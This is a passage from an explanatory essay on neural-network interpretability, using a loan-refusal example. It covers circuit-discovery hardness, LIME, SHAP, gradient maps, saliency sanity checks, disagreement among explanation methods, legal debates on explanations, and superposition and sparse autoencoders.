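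Step 5 goes further still. Even if some of a model's behaviour escapes every set of rules, some of its valuable behaviour may not. Goodfire's work on Alzheimer's disease would be a counterexample if its results hold up, because a simple formula based on the lengths of DNA fragments captured part of what made the network useful.

Cheng also uses a parable from the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Chinese text, to explain why rules should fail. In the parable, Cook Ding carves an ox with perfect skill. In Cheng's reading, no list of rules could convey that skill, because everything depends on everything else. The best angle for the wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade is, which depends on the force of the last stroke. Cheng argues that language, logic and even mathematical formulas are discrete, while skills like this one and the workings of a network are continuous.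 Demichelis similarly writes that if engineers had to fix rigid rules in a network to make it explainable, it would lose the flexibility that makes it useful.

But mathematicians have handled such mutual dependence for centuries. Every planet pulls on every other planet at every moment, and Newton's laws describe this in a few lines. The network is also less continuous than Cheng suggests, because a digital computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits. As for Demichelis's worry, describing the rules that a trained network follows does not change the network. The network that learned to add by rotation added just as well after researchers explained it.

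Cheng thinks that Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out a language model explaining itself. The theorem shows that a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove. It does not prevent a system from describing itself. Gödel's proof works by encoding statements about a system's proofs as statements within the system, and programmers can write programs that print their own code. Cheng adds that if a larger model explained a smaller one, someone would have to explain the larger model. But people can test an explanation without knowing how its source works, for instance by removing the parts of the smaller model that the explanation mentions and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

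Cheng wants researchers to keep trying. He thinks they can reduce the most dangerous blind spots and understand particular causes, even if a complete explanation is out of reach.

### The search for small circuits

A network may contain a circuit, a set of connected neurons that can reproduce a given output without the rest of the network. If the circuit is small, a person has only a few neurons to study. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, investigated how hard it is to find such a circuit.

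The lender's network has 100 neurons in its two layers. The obvious method is to try every set of neurons up to a certain size and check whether it still produces the refusal. A computer checking a billion sets a second would need about five hours for all sets of up to 10 neurons, and about 22,000 years for all sets of up to 20.

Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard. Computer scientists generally believe, though they have not proved, that no method can solve every case of such a problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of its size. Keeping the network shallow does not remove the difficulty. Several kinds of approximation, such as accepting a circuit a few neurons larger than the smallest one, are also intractable. Other searches are easier:

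| What the search must find | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| At most u neurons that reproduce the output for one input | NP-complete: among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check |
| At most u neurons that reproduce the output for every input | Believed to be harder still |
| At most u neurons whose removal changes the output for one input | NP-complete |
| A working circuit of any size for one input, with at least one neuron it cannot do without | Feasible |
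| Neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another | Feasible |

The same methods apply to the question of which few facts were enough to guarantee the refusal, whatever the other facts had been. This question is closer to the applicant's, and answering it is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer between its inputs and its output. The lender's ten facts form only 1,024 possible sets, but a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, which form far too many sets to try.

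To support the strong claim, someone would have to argue that people can understand a network only through its small circuits, and that no method can reliably find these circuits. Adolfi and colleagues do not conclude that such networks are beyond understanding. They write that their results "should not paralyze efforts to interpret neural network models".

A proof of NP-hardness applies to the worst cases, and other cases may be easy. Airlines, for example, usually find good enough solutions to NP-hard scheduling problems. Adolfi and colleagues show that the search for a circuit that works on one input can be converted into a standard logic problem, for which good software already exists. Trained networks might also have an orderly structure that makes circuits easier to find, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this.

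The proofs are also about how hard it is to find a circuit, which is different from how hard it is to understand one. A sudoku puzzle may take hours to solve, but anyone can check the completed grid in a minute. The strong claim requires showing that some networks have no small circuit, or none that means anything to a person, and hardness results don't show either of these.

These results are more informative about the methods researchers already use. One popular program removes parts of a network one at a time whenever the removal makes little difference. Because it runs quickly, it probably cannot always find the smallest circuit. Adolfi and colleagues argue that it instead finds circuits with at least one essential neuron and possibly many superfluous ones. Such a circuit may match the network on the inputs researchers tested but fail on others, since finding a circuit that matches on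 every input is a harder problem. Later work, such as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), has pursued automated searches with provable guarantees.

### Training as a complex system

Stein and Raidl look for limits to understanding in the training process. They compare it to the complex systems of natural science, in which many parts interact and a pattern emerges without central control. The weights correspond to the states of the parts, the training data to the environment, and the rule for updating the weights to the laws of motion. In such a system, a tiny difference at the start can lead to a very different outcome, just as the slightest push can decide which side of a roof a ball on the ridge rolls down. Because such properties limit how well people can understand a process and are basic to training, Stein and Raidl conclude, as mentioned in the first section, that some opacity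 may be irreducible.

The trained network may still be understandable, just as someone who finds the ball in the left-hand gutter can explain why it stays there without knowing which gust of wind tipped it. Stein and Raidl think that understanding learning better would most likely help people understand predictions too, but they do not argue that it is necessary.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* starts from many of the same facts but reaches a hopeful conclusion. It describes the main obstacle as "not opacity, but complexity". Deep learning researchers already know the governing equations, which scientists studying natural systems often have to infer from observations, and they can record every weight at every step. The proposed theory would therefore resemble the physics of gases, which deals with temperature and pressure instead of individual molecules.

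Parts of such a theory already exist. Researchers have found scaling laws, which in their simplest form relate a network's error to the amount of computation C used in training:

loss = a · C^(−b)

Engineers fit a and b to the results of earlier training runs. If b were 0.05, ten times as much computation would reduce the loss by about 11%. Nguyen notes that such laws have held across many orders of magnitude, so engineers can estimate the result of an expensive training run before paying for it. He adds that few theories of deep learning apply as far beyond their original setting as theories in physics do.

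This is a good reply to pessimism about learning, but it has little bearing on individual decisions, because the theory would mainly cover averages and other summary statistics. It might predict how often the lender's network will be wrong without explaining any particular refusal, just as the gas laws do not give the path of a single molecule.

### Leaving things out

Demichelis and the supporters of a scientific theory both compare a complete explanation to a map as large as the territory. Demichelis takes the image from a Jorge Luis Borges story in which an empire's mapmakers produce such a map and later generations find it useless. A useful explanation, like a useful map, must leave things out. Demichelis sees this as a reason to give up hope of full transparency, while the theory's supporters see it as a reason to look for the right level of detail.

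The right level of explanation may depend on the question. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the real one. They doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts, and propose judging each division by how well it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and make changes.

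This reply weakens the arguments that require an explanation to be complete, including Rao's and Cheng's. If the applicant asks whether paying off the cards would have changed the decision, the lender can run the network again with the cards paid off and give an exact yes or no. Neither the applicant nor the lender needs to understand the other 3,000 or so multiplications.

But an explanation can safely leave out only what makes no difference to the question. Suppose the applicant asks why the risk came to 27%, and the true answer involves thousands of small effects with no common description. A short answer that mentions only three of them would mislead. A more modest version of the strong claim is more plausible: for some questions about some decisions, every true and informative answer is too long for a person to follow. The trillion cells in rule 30 suggest how this could happen, but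 none of the arguments above proves that it happens in a network people use.

### Whether people need to know the mechanism

Some critics think the debate focuses too much on mechanisms. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that no computer system is wholly inscrutable, because people build every system for a purpose and decide that it is good enough to use. Others can ask what the designers wanted, what they assumed and how they tested the system. They can also study its inputs, its outputs and its effects on people. Kroll blames companies that cannot answer such questions. He calls the use of inadequate technology "malpractice" and says that describing a system as inscrutable excuses the people who control it.

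He gives the example of a credit model that learns to judge borrowers by the quality of their clothes. People with high incomes may wear better clothes, but wearing them does not make anyone more likely to repay. A careful lender would discover this during testing and reject the model, without having to explain any individual decision.

Kroll is right that responsibility does not disappear when a mechanism is obscure. But testers find only the problems they think to look for. A lender would notice a column for clothing in its data, but medical researchers did not expect X-rays to reveal patients' recorded race until they trained networks to predict it. Kroll also accepts that the mechanisms of learned systems are generally hard to understand. His argument shows that people can hold a company to account for its model, but not that they can follow the model's decisions.

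In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan questions whether there is a well-defined "black box problem". She argues that words such as "interpretable" and "explicable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a technical method has achieved them. She also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and that there may be other ways to achieve those ends. For example, an auditor can check whether a lender's network treats two groups differently by comparing its decisions on applicants from both, without examining how the network works internally.

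The vagueness Krishnan objects to affects the strong claim as much as the demand for explanations. "Nobody can understand this decision" may be true if understanding means following every multiplication, and false if it means knowing which changes would reverse the outcome. Her point about purposes is persuasive for lending but applies less well to science. The researchers who studied the Alzheimer's network wanted to know what it had detected in the blood, which they could not have learned from a perfect record of correct diagnoses.

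### Human decisions are opaque too

Kroll mentions in passing another reply, that we do not understand how people make decisions either. Nobody can trace a loan officer's refusal through the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain. Banks and courts still rely on human judgement, so it seems unfair to demand more of a network. This parity argument extends the strong claim to people rather than refuting it, and implies that opacity is no special objection to machines.

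Nguyen points out that we routinely explain what people do by their beliefs, desires and intentions, even when we know nothing about their neurons. "The officer believed that the applicant would not repay" explains a decision at a useful level, and the applicant can challenge it by asking what the belief was based on. Nguyen argues that networks do not readily allow explanations of this kind, which leaves a wide gap between their low-level workings and general descriptions of their behaviour.

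A defender of parity can answer that human explanations can be unfaithful too. An officer who disliked the applicant's accent may sincerely blame the late payment. The defender is right that real networks shouldn't be compared with ideal people. But a lifetime's experience of how human beliefs lead to actions helps us notice when a person's reason is implausible. We have far less experience with networks, and their mistakes can be unlike ours. For example, an invisible change to a photograph can make a network call a dog a cat.

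Scale also matters. An applicant refused by one loan officer may succeed with another who has different prejudices. If a single network handles every application, everyone with the same combination of facts as a refused applicant is refused too.

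## Explaining one decision from its inputs and outputs

A lender can learn a lot about a network without looking inside it, by changing details of an application and running the network again. Several popular explanation methods automate this and reduce the results to a list of important inputs, a map of the parts of an image that mattered, or a change that would have reversed the decision. These methods have exposed models that relied on the wrong information. But different methods often give different explanations of the same decision, and even a single method's explanation can depend on a setting that the applicant doesn't know about.

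### Counterfactual explanations

"With 2,000 more in income, you would have got the loan" is a counterfactual explanation: it names a change to the input that would have changed the decision. To find one, a program searches for the acceptable application x′ that is closest to the real one, x:

minimise distance(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≤ 10%

Here f is the network's estimate of the risk and 10% is the lender's limit. Someone has to decide what "closest" means, for instance how much extra income is equivalent to closing one credit line. *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) reports that the legal scholar Sandra Wachter doubts that European data protection law already gives people a right to an explanation. She wants the law to provide for indirect explanations that do not require "opening the black box".

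A decision usually has many counterfactuals. In the points table example from the first section, one was paying off the cards and closing two credit lines. Paying off the cards and either taking out a mortgage or waiting twelve years to turn 52 would also have changed the decision.

Anyone who can run the model can check these counterfactuals, so they can be exactly true without describing how the model works. But they are true only of the model. The table takes off a point for having a mortgage, but taking out a mortgage wouldn't necessarily make this applicant more likely to repay. The lender may also have retrained the model by the time the applicant has acted on the advice.

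### Fitting a simple formula near one input

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", approximates a model's behaviour near a single input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe these steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of a photograph.
2. Make thousands of variants by removing random words or greying out random patches, and run the model on each one.
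3. Give more weight to variants that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a weighted sum with only a few terms, perhaps ten, to the model's outputs.

The fitting step chooses the simple formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

The sum runs over the variants z. D is the distance between a variant and the original input x, and σ sets how quickly the weight π falls with distance. The terms of g are the explanation.

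Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a model that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism. The model was right on 94% of the test posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. On a new collection of web pages, the model's accuracy was only 57.3%. A second model, trained after the researchers had removed many such words, did worse on the original test (88.6%) but better on the new pages (69.0%). Non-experts recruited online were good at picking the better model when they saw both models' explanations side by side.

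In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its 20 training photographs stood in snow and none of the huskies did, so it learned to label snowy pictures "wolf". The researchers showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning.

| | Before seeing LIME's explanations | After |
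|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations seem to have helped, although the study had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations. The flaw was also easy to recognise once the explanation highlighted it, because snow is familiar to most people.

### Dividing the output among the inputs

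Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a shared cost among the players who ran it up. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made them the basis of SHAP, which treats the inputs as the players and the model's output as the cost. With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

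The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. In the simplest version, v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the values of some reference case, called the baseline. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives an equivalent calculation. It starts from the baseline, switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the output. An input's Shapley value is the average change from switching that input, taken over all possible orders.

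Suppose a lender uses the rule f = x₁ · x₂, where x₁ is 1 if the borrower has a late payment and x₂ is 1 if the borrower uses credit cards heavily. Each is 0 otherwise. An output of 1 means refusal, so the lender refuses only borrowers with both problems. Our applicant has both, so f = 1 · 1 = 1.

| Baseline | Order of switching | Change from late payment | Change from card use |
|---|---|---|---|
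| Neither problem (0, 0) | Late payment first | 0 | 1 |
| | Card use first | 1 | 0 |
| | **Average** | **0.5** | **0.5** |
| Late payment only (1, 0) | Late payment first | 0 | 1 |
| | Card use first | 0 | 1 |
| | **Average** | **0** | **1** |

The rule and the decision are the same in both cases, but the explanations differ. If the lender compares the applicant with a borrower who has neither problem, the two problems contribute equally to the decision. If the comparison is with another borrower who has paid late, card use accounts for the whole decision. Both explanations are correct, but an applicant who sees only the scores cannot tell which comparison the lender made.

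The ambiguity almost disappears when the model is a plain sum. If f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ), every order of switching gives the same result:

φᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ)

where x′ is the baseline. On the points table, take as the baseline a borrower of the same age with unused cards, few credit lines, no mortgage and no late payments, whose total is 0. Our applicant's Shapley values are then 9 for the late payment, 6 for card use and 1 for the number of credit lines. These are simply the lines of the table, and the method would likewise return the terms of the additive crime-rate formula. A different baseline would only subtract a constant from each line. But someone who has the table doesn't need the method.

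### Choosing the baseline

Lundberg and Lee present their scores as the unique solution with a set of desirable properties. Sundararajan and Najmi object that the many ways to apply Shapley values to a model give very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless".

A common baseline sets every input to zero, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that this can mislead because the meaning of zero may be arbitrary. Another approach averages over many baselines. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common ways to fill in the missing inputs: drawing them at random from the data, drawing them from cases that resemble the applicant on the inputs already switched, or following a model of how the inputs cause one another.

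Using only similar cases can give credit to inputs that the model never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi demonstrate this with the model f = y², which ignores a second input, x. In their data, x and y are both 5 in one rare case and small otherwise. Knowing that x is 5 therefore reveals that y is 5, and the method gives each of them half the credit for the high output. In a real model of diabetes progression that used three of its ten inputs, the other seven also received non-zero scores. An auditor could wrongly conclude from such scores that a lender's model used a forbidden input.

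The freedom to choose a baseline can also be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest explaining a loan refusal with a baseline that matches the applicant on everything the applicant cannot change, such as age. Only features the applicant can change then receive scores.

### Gradient maps

For images, researchers often use gradients. A gradient map applies the kind of calculation used in training to the pixels instead of the weights. It shows how the score S for a label, such as "dog", would respond to a tiny change in each pixel xᵢ:

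map at pixel i = ∂S/∂xᵢ

The program then displays these numbers as an image, usually with the pixels that the output is most sensitive to shown brightest. Computing the numbers requires access to the network's parameters, or at least to its derivatives, but the image describes only how outputs respond to inputs.

A gradient can be close to zero even for a part of the image that decided the label. If a dog's face has already pushed the score to its maximum, a slight change to the face makes no difference. Integrated gradients addresses this problem by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline, often a black image, to the real one:

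IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Like Shapley values, integrated gradients scores add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline, but the two methods can divide that difference differently. For the function (x₁ + x₂)³ at the point (5, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline, Sundararajan and Najmi calculate that integrated gradients assigns 180 to x₁ and 36 to x₂, while Shapley values assign them 170 and 46.

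### Maps of networks with random weights

A saliency map that highlights a bird looks convincing, but it also matches what a person would expect to see. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer et al., 2018) introduced two tests of whether such maps depend on what a network has learned.

In the first test, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back until no learned weights remained. For a large image-recognition network, this took 17 stages. A map that reflects the learned function should change substantially as the weights are randomized. The maps from plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, a method that uses gradients from one of the network's late layers. But the maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while calculating the gradient, and from guided GradCAM,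 which combines guided backpropagation with GradCAM, stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomized.

For its second test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network did no better than guessing on new images, because the labels it had memorised were unrelated to what the images showed. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant to the network's decision.

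When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights, the signs of the integrated gradients scores quickly lost any relation to the original ones, but the outline of the bird remained visible. They attribute the outline to the multiplication in the formula, because multiplying an image by random numbers gives a noisy picture of the same image. They also found that some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network.

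*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the test's results depend on the images used. Guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. The original images mostly had one main object, so a trained network and a random one might both respond to it. This result weakens the case against guided backpropagation, but it also confirms that looking at a map of a single object cannot establish whether the map is faithful. Some methods that examine a network's internal activity have a similar problem with untrained networks.

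Even a faithful saliency map shows only which parts of an image the network used, not why those parts favoured a particular label. Rudin gives maps for one photograph of a dog that explain the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

### When methods disagree

The rule f = x₁ · x₂ is simple enough that we can apply several methods to it by hand and compare them. We let the inputs vary continuously to compute the gradient. For LIME, we fit a constant and one term per input to the four possible combinations of input values.

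| Method | Late payment | Card use |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values from (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values from (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 |
| LIME, all combinations weighted equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME, almost no weight on the most distant one | 1 | 1 |

Each row measures something slightly different. The gradient measures the effect of changing one input while the other stays fixed, whereas Shapley values divide the whole difference from a baseline among the inputs. LIME's result depends on σ, which sets how quickly a variant's weight falls with distance.

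For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which inputs came top, in what order, and whether each one counted for or against the outcome. They did not mind differences in the raw scores, since the methods use different scales. One interviewee recalled a loan refusal for which one method indicated that a past bankruptcy had counted towards refusing and another that it had counted against.

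Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measurements. The simplest is the share of top inputs that two explanations have in common:

agreement = (number of inputs in both top-k lists) / k

If two lists of five inputs share three, the agreement is 0.6. The researchers compared six methods on four datasets and eight models, from simple logistic regression to large image networks, and found that the methods often disagreed.

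They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. Data scientists would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but two methods can agree and both be unfaithful.

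The evidence that explanations help people make better decisions was already mixed. Besides the encouraging results with LIME, Krishna and colleagues cite a study in which data scientists misunderstood the leading tools and could not use them effectively to find faults in models. In another study, people became worse at noticing a model's mistakes when the model was supposedly easy to interpret.

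### An impossibility theorem

Some disagreements might disappear with better methods, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a whole class of methods cannot reliably answer certain questions. Imagine two networks that give our applicant the following risks as card use varies and everything else stays the same:

| Card use | Network A | Network B |
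|---|---|---|
| 0% (baseline) | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 60% (the applicant) | 27% | 27% |
| 70% | 24% | 34% |

Only card use differs between the applicant and the baseline. Shapley values and integrated gradients therefore both give card use a score of 27 − 10 = 17 percentage points, for either network. But using the cards a little less would lower the risk in network B and raise it in network A, so an applicant who knows only the score cannot tell whether to use the cards more or less.

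The theorem generalises this example. It applies under these conditions:

- The method is *complete*, which means that its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline.
- The method is *linear*. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then the score for an input depends only on that input's function.
- The possible models include functions made of enough straight pieces, as neural networks of reasonable size do.
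- The baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The input varies continuously, or at least takes more than a few values.

Shapley values and integrated gradients meet the first two conditions. When the other conditions also hold, nobody can, in general, use the scores alone to do better than guessing at whether raising an input would raise the output, or whether the model responds to that input at all. A score of zero does not establish that an input is irrelevant. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of clinical trials that concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

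"Guessing" has a strict meaning here. A user's way of reading the scores must work for every model in the class, so a single misleading model makes it fail. Real networks might rarely be so misleading, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found that the methods failed on average, both in a calculation with simple polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. The theorem does not cover linear models, for which most methods give the right answer, or plain gradients, which correctly describe the effect of a very small change.

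*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) considers the theorem unsurprising, because it amounts to showing that a linear model cannot capture a complicated one. The paper proves that standard attribution also fails on very simple functions if they contain even one group of correlated inputs, and it recommends scoring groups instead. For the rule f = x₁ · x₂, a group score could assign the refusal to the late payment and card use together, which would avoid splitting it between them when there is no natural way to do so.

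Retraining can also change which inputs a network relies on, even when the applicants and the accuracy stay the same. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a network that relies on the first, and another may produce an equally accurate network that relies on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each network then has to change when the lender retrains. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, uses this observation in a short proof that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

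### Rudin's objection and the legal one

As the first section described, Rudin argues that an explanation that agreed with a model everywhere would be the model itself. She adds that an explanation that is right for 90% of cases is wrong for the other 10%, so a person who does not know which group a case belongs to cannot rely on it.

The problem is less serious for LIME, whose formula only has to fit the model near one input. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the program can measure this fit and report it to the user. The objection does not apply to a counterfactual, which is only a claim that the model gives one output for one application and a different output for another.

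A real dispute resembles Rudin's imagined case of an explanation that wrongly blames race. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a secret formula that courts use to assess risk. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on it too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. She would prefer to call models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

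Babic and Cohen object to methods such as LIME and SHAP as a basis for law. A Canadian bill of 2022, for example, would have entitled people to "the reasons or principal factors" behind an automated prediction about them. Babic and Cohen argue that these methods cannot supply those reasons or factors. They imagine a law school that uses a small network to decide admissions from only college grades and scores on the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. A straight line fits the network's boundary between acceptance and rejection well for LSAT scores around 165. But an applicant with a score of 175 who relied on the line would aim for a grade average of about 3.0, when the network requires 3.4.

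LIME would avoid this mistake by fitting a new line for the applicant with 175. Babic and Cohen respond that the school would then give different applicants different accounts of its rule, and they call such explanations "insincere-by-design". But these accounts may all be right, because the same rule can have a steep slope near one applicant and a gentle slope near another. The school would mislead applicants only if it presented a local slope as the rule for everyone.

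In their more troubling comparison, a judge refuses a prisoner parole, and a court clerk who is asked for the reason looks through that morning's cases. Everyone who got parole had earned a high school diploma in prison, so the clerk gives the prisoner's lack of one as the reason. But the pattern could just as well be a coincidence, as it would be if everyone who got parole had worn a blue T-shirt.

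The comparison only partly fits LIME. The clerk cannot ask the judge to decide the case again with a diploma added, but LIME can run the model on as many altered cases as it needs. If the model ignores shirt colour, changing it will not affect the output. The clerk's mistake is much closer to that of the version of Shapley values that uses only similar cases, which can assign importance to an input the model doesn't use because it occurs alongside one the model does use.

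Gillian Hadfield, another legal scholar, thinks the actual reason matters less. In her view, a bank that refuses a loan owes the applicant a legitimate justification that is consistent with the facts, such as a low credit score, whether or not that affected the algorithm's decision. Babic and Cohen reply that people need the actual reason to plan. Suppose a pilot slows down because of cloud but tells the pilot behind that the gap between them had grown too wide. The next time they meet cloud, the second pilot will not slow down, and they may collide. Likewise, an applicant who improves a credit score that never affected the decision will be refused again.

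Babic and Cohen prefer interpretable models wherever they are practical, but would not require them everywhere, because in fields such as medicine this could mean accepting less accurate models. They tentatively support banning opaque models in some cases that involve democratic freedoms or fair procedure. They also argue that we can demand real reasons from algorithms because interpretable models supply them, whereas judges may not know their own motives. This argument works for lending and perhaps parole, but not for tasks where no interpretable model performs nearly as well as an opaque one.

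### What repeated runs can establish

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting with a specific question and running the model as many times as needed to answer it. Two extra runs, at 50% and 70% card use, are enough to tell networks A and B apart, which no single score could do. A researcher can test whether a network that diagnoses disease from X-rays relies on a hospital's watermark by adding the mark to some images, removing it from others, and checking whether the diagnoses change. Gradients measure only how the output responds to a very small change in the input.

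It is hard to know what to test, but LIME can help. In another experiment with the online posts, people with no training in machine learning looked at LIME's explanations and crossed out words that seemed irrelevant. After three rounds, which took each person less than eleven minutes on average, the retrained models did much better on the new web pages. The improvement confirmed what people had suspected from the explanations.

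Testing one input at a time can miss an important one. Suppose a second lender refuses anyone with a late payment *or* heavy card use. For an applicant with both, removing either problem alone changes nothing, so neither seems to matter. Ribeiro and colleagues found that a method based on single removals did badly on decision trees for this reason. Shapley values measured from (0, 0) do give each problem a score of 0.5. But the scores are the same for the first lender, who refuses only borrowers with both problems, although that lender's applicant needs to fix only one problem and the second lender's needs to fix both. Running all four combinations would reveal the difference, but a photograph has far too many combinations to run.

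Someone also has to choose which parts of the input to change. LIME usually divides a photograph into patches, and Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", because the tone does not belong to any one patch. A programmer could solve that problem by including restoring the normal colours among the changes LIME tests. Nobody yet knows what the equivalent change would be for the invisible patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in ordinary photographs.

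## Reading the computation inside the network

Running a model again and again shows how its output depends on its inputs, but not what it does in between. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what happens in between by studying the network's neurons and connections. They succeeded with the small network that adds by rotation. For networks that label photographs or write text, they have had trouble even deciding what parts to divide the network into. Around 2023, many of them stopped treating single neurons as the parts. In October 2026, one of the people who had helped persuade them to stop announced that he had been wrong.

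### A neuron for cats and cars

InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014, was the field's first test case. Some of its neurons were easy to label, such as those that responded to curves. But *Zoom In* (2020), by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, described a neuron, 4e:55, that responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic because it responds to several things that a person would see as unrelated.

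Polysemantic neurons make a network's decisions hard to explain. If neuron 4e:55 is active when the network labels a photograph, we can't tell from that neuron whether the network detected whiskers or headlights. The problem seemed worse in language models. One neuron in a small model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the AI company Anthropic had that model's neurons rated on a scale up to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

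### Three features in two neurons

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons because features share neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored the idea in very small networks.

Take three features (cats, cars and trumpets) and a layer of only two neurons, whose values can be negative. Give each feature a direction at 120° to the other two:

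cat = (1, 0)

car = (−0.5, 0.87)

trumpet = (−0.5, −0.87)

When a photograph contains a cat, the two neurons take the values 1 and 0. To read a feature, a later neuron multiplies these values by the feature's direction and adds the products. For the cat this gives 1 · 1 + 0 · 0 = 1. For the car and the trumpet it gives −0.5, because the cosine of 120° is −0.5. These two values are interference, since the photograph contains neither a car nor a trumpet. If the later neuron replaces negative sums with zero, as the neurons in the lender's network did, the interference disappears.

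| In the photograph | The two neurons | Read-out for cat, car, trumpet | With negatives cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Cat and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With two features present, the read-outs are correct but half as strong as they should be. With all three, the directions cancel out and the network detects nothing. These errors matter little if the features are rare. If each appears in 1% of photographs, independently of the others, only about 3 photographs in 10,000 contain more than one. A layer with thousands of neurons has room for far more directions than neurons, with little interference between them.

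The directions in this example are arbitrary. Rotating all three by 90° leaves every read-out unchanged but makes the first neuron respond to trumpets instead of cats. If large networks work this way, we can learn very little about the computation from the mixture of things that activates a neuron. But there may still be a list of understandable features to recover, so superposition was a bigger problem for studying individual neurons than for studying whole networks.

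### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Goodfire used on the Alzheimer's network, tries to recover that list as a large dictionary of features. Let x be the list of numbers that describes the activity at one point in the network. The autoencoder computes

h = σ(W₁(x − b) + c)

x′ = W₂h + b

Here σ again replaces negative values with zero. Each number in h is the strength of one dictionary entry, and there are usually many more entries than numbers in x. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one entry, so x′ is an attempt to rebuild x by adding up the active entries. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b and c to minimise

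loss = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² + λ · Σ hⱼ

The first sum penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises the use of dictionary entries, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. With the right dictionary, the autoencoder would rewrite the activity (1, 0) from our example as "cat: 1, car: 0, trumpet: 0". Someone then has to label the entries, usually by giving a language model the texts or images that activate each entry and asking it what those texts or images have in common.

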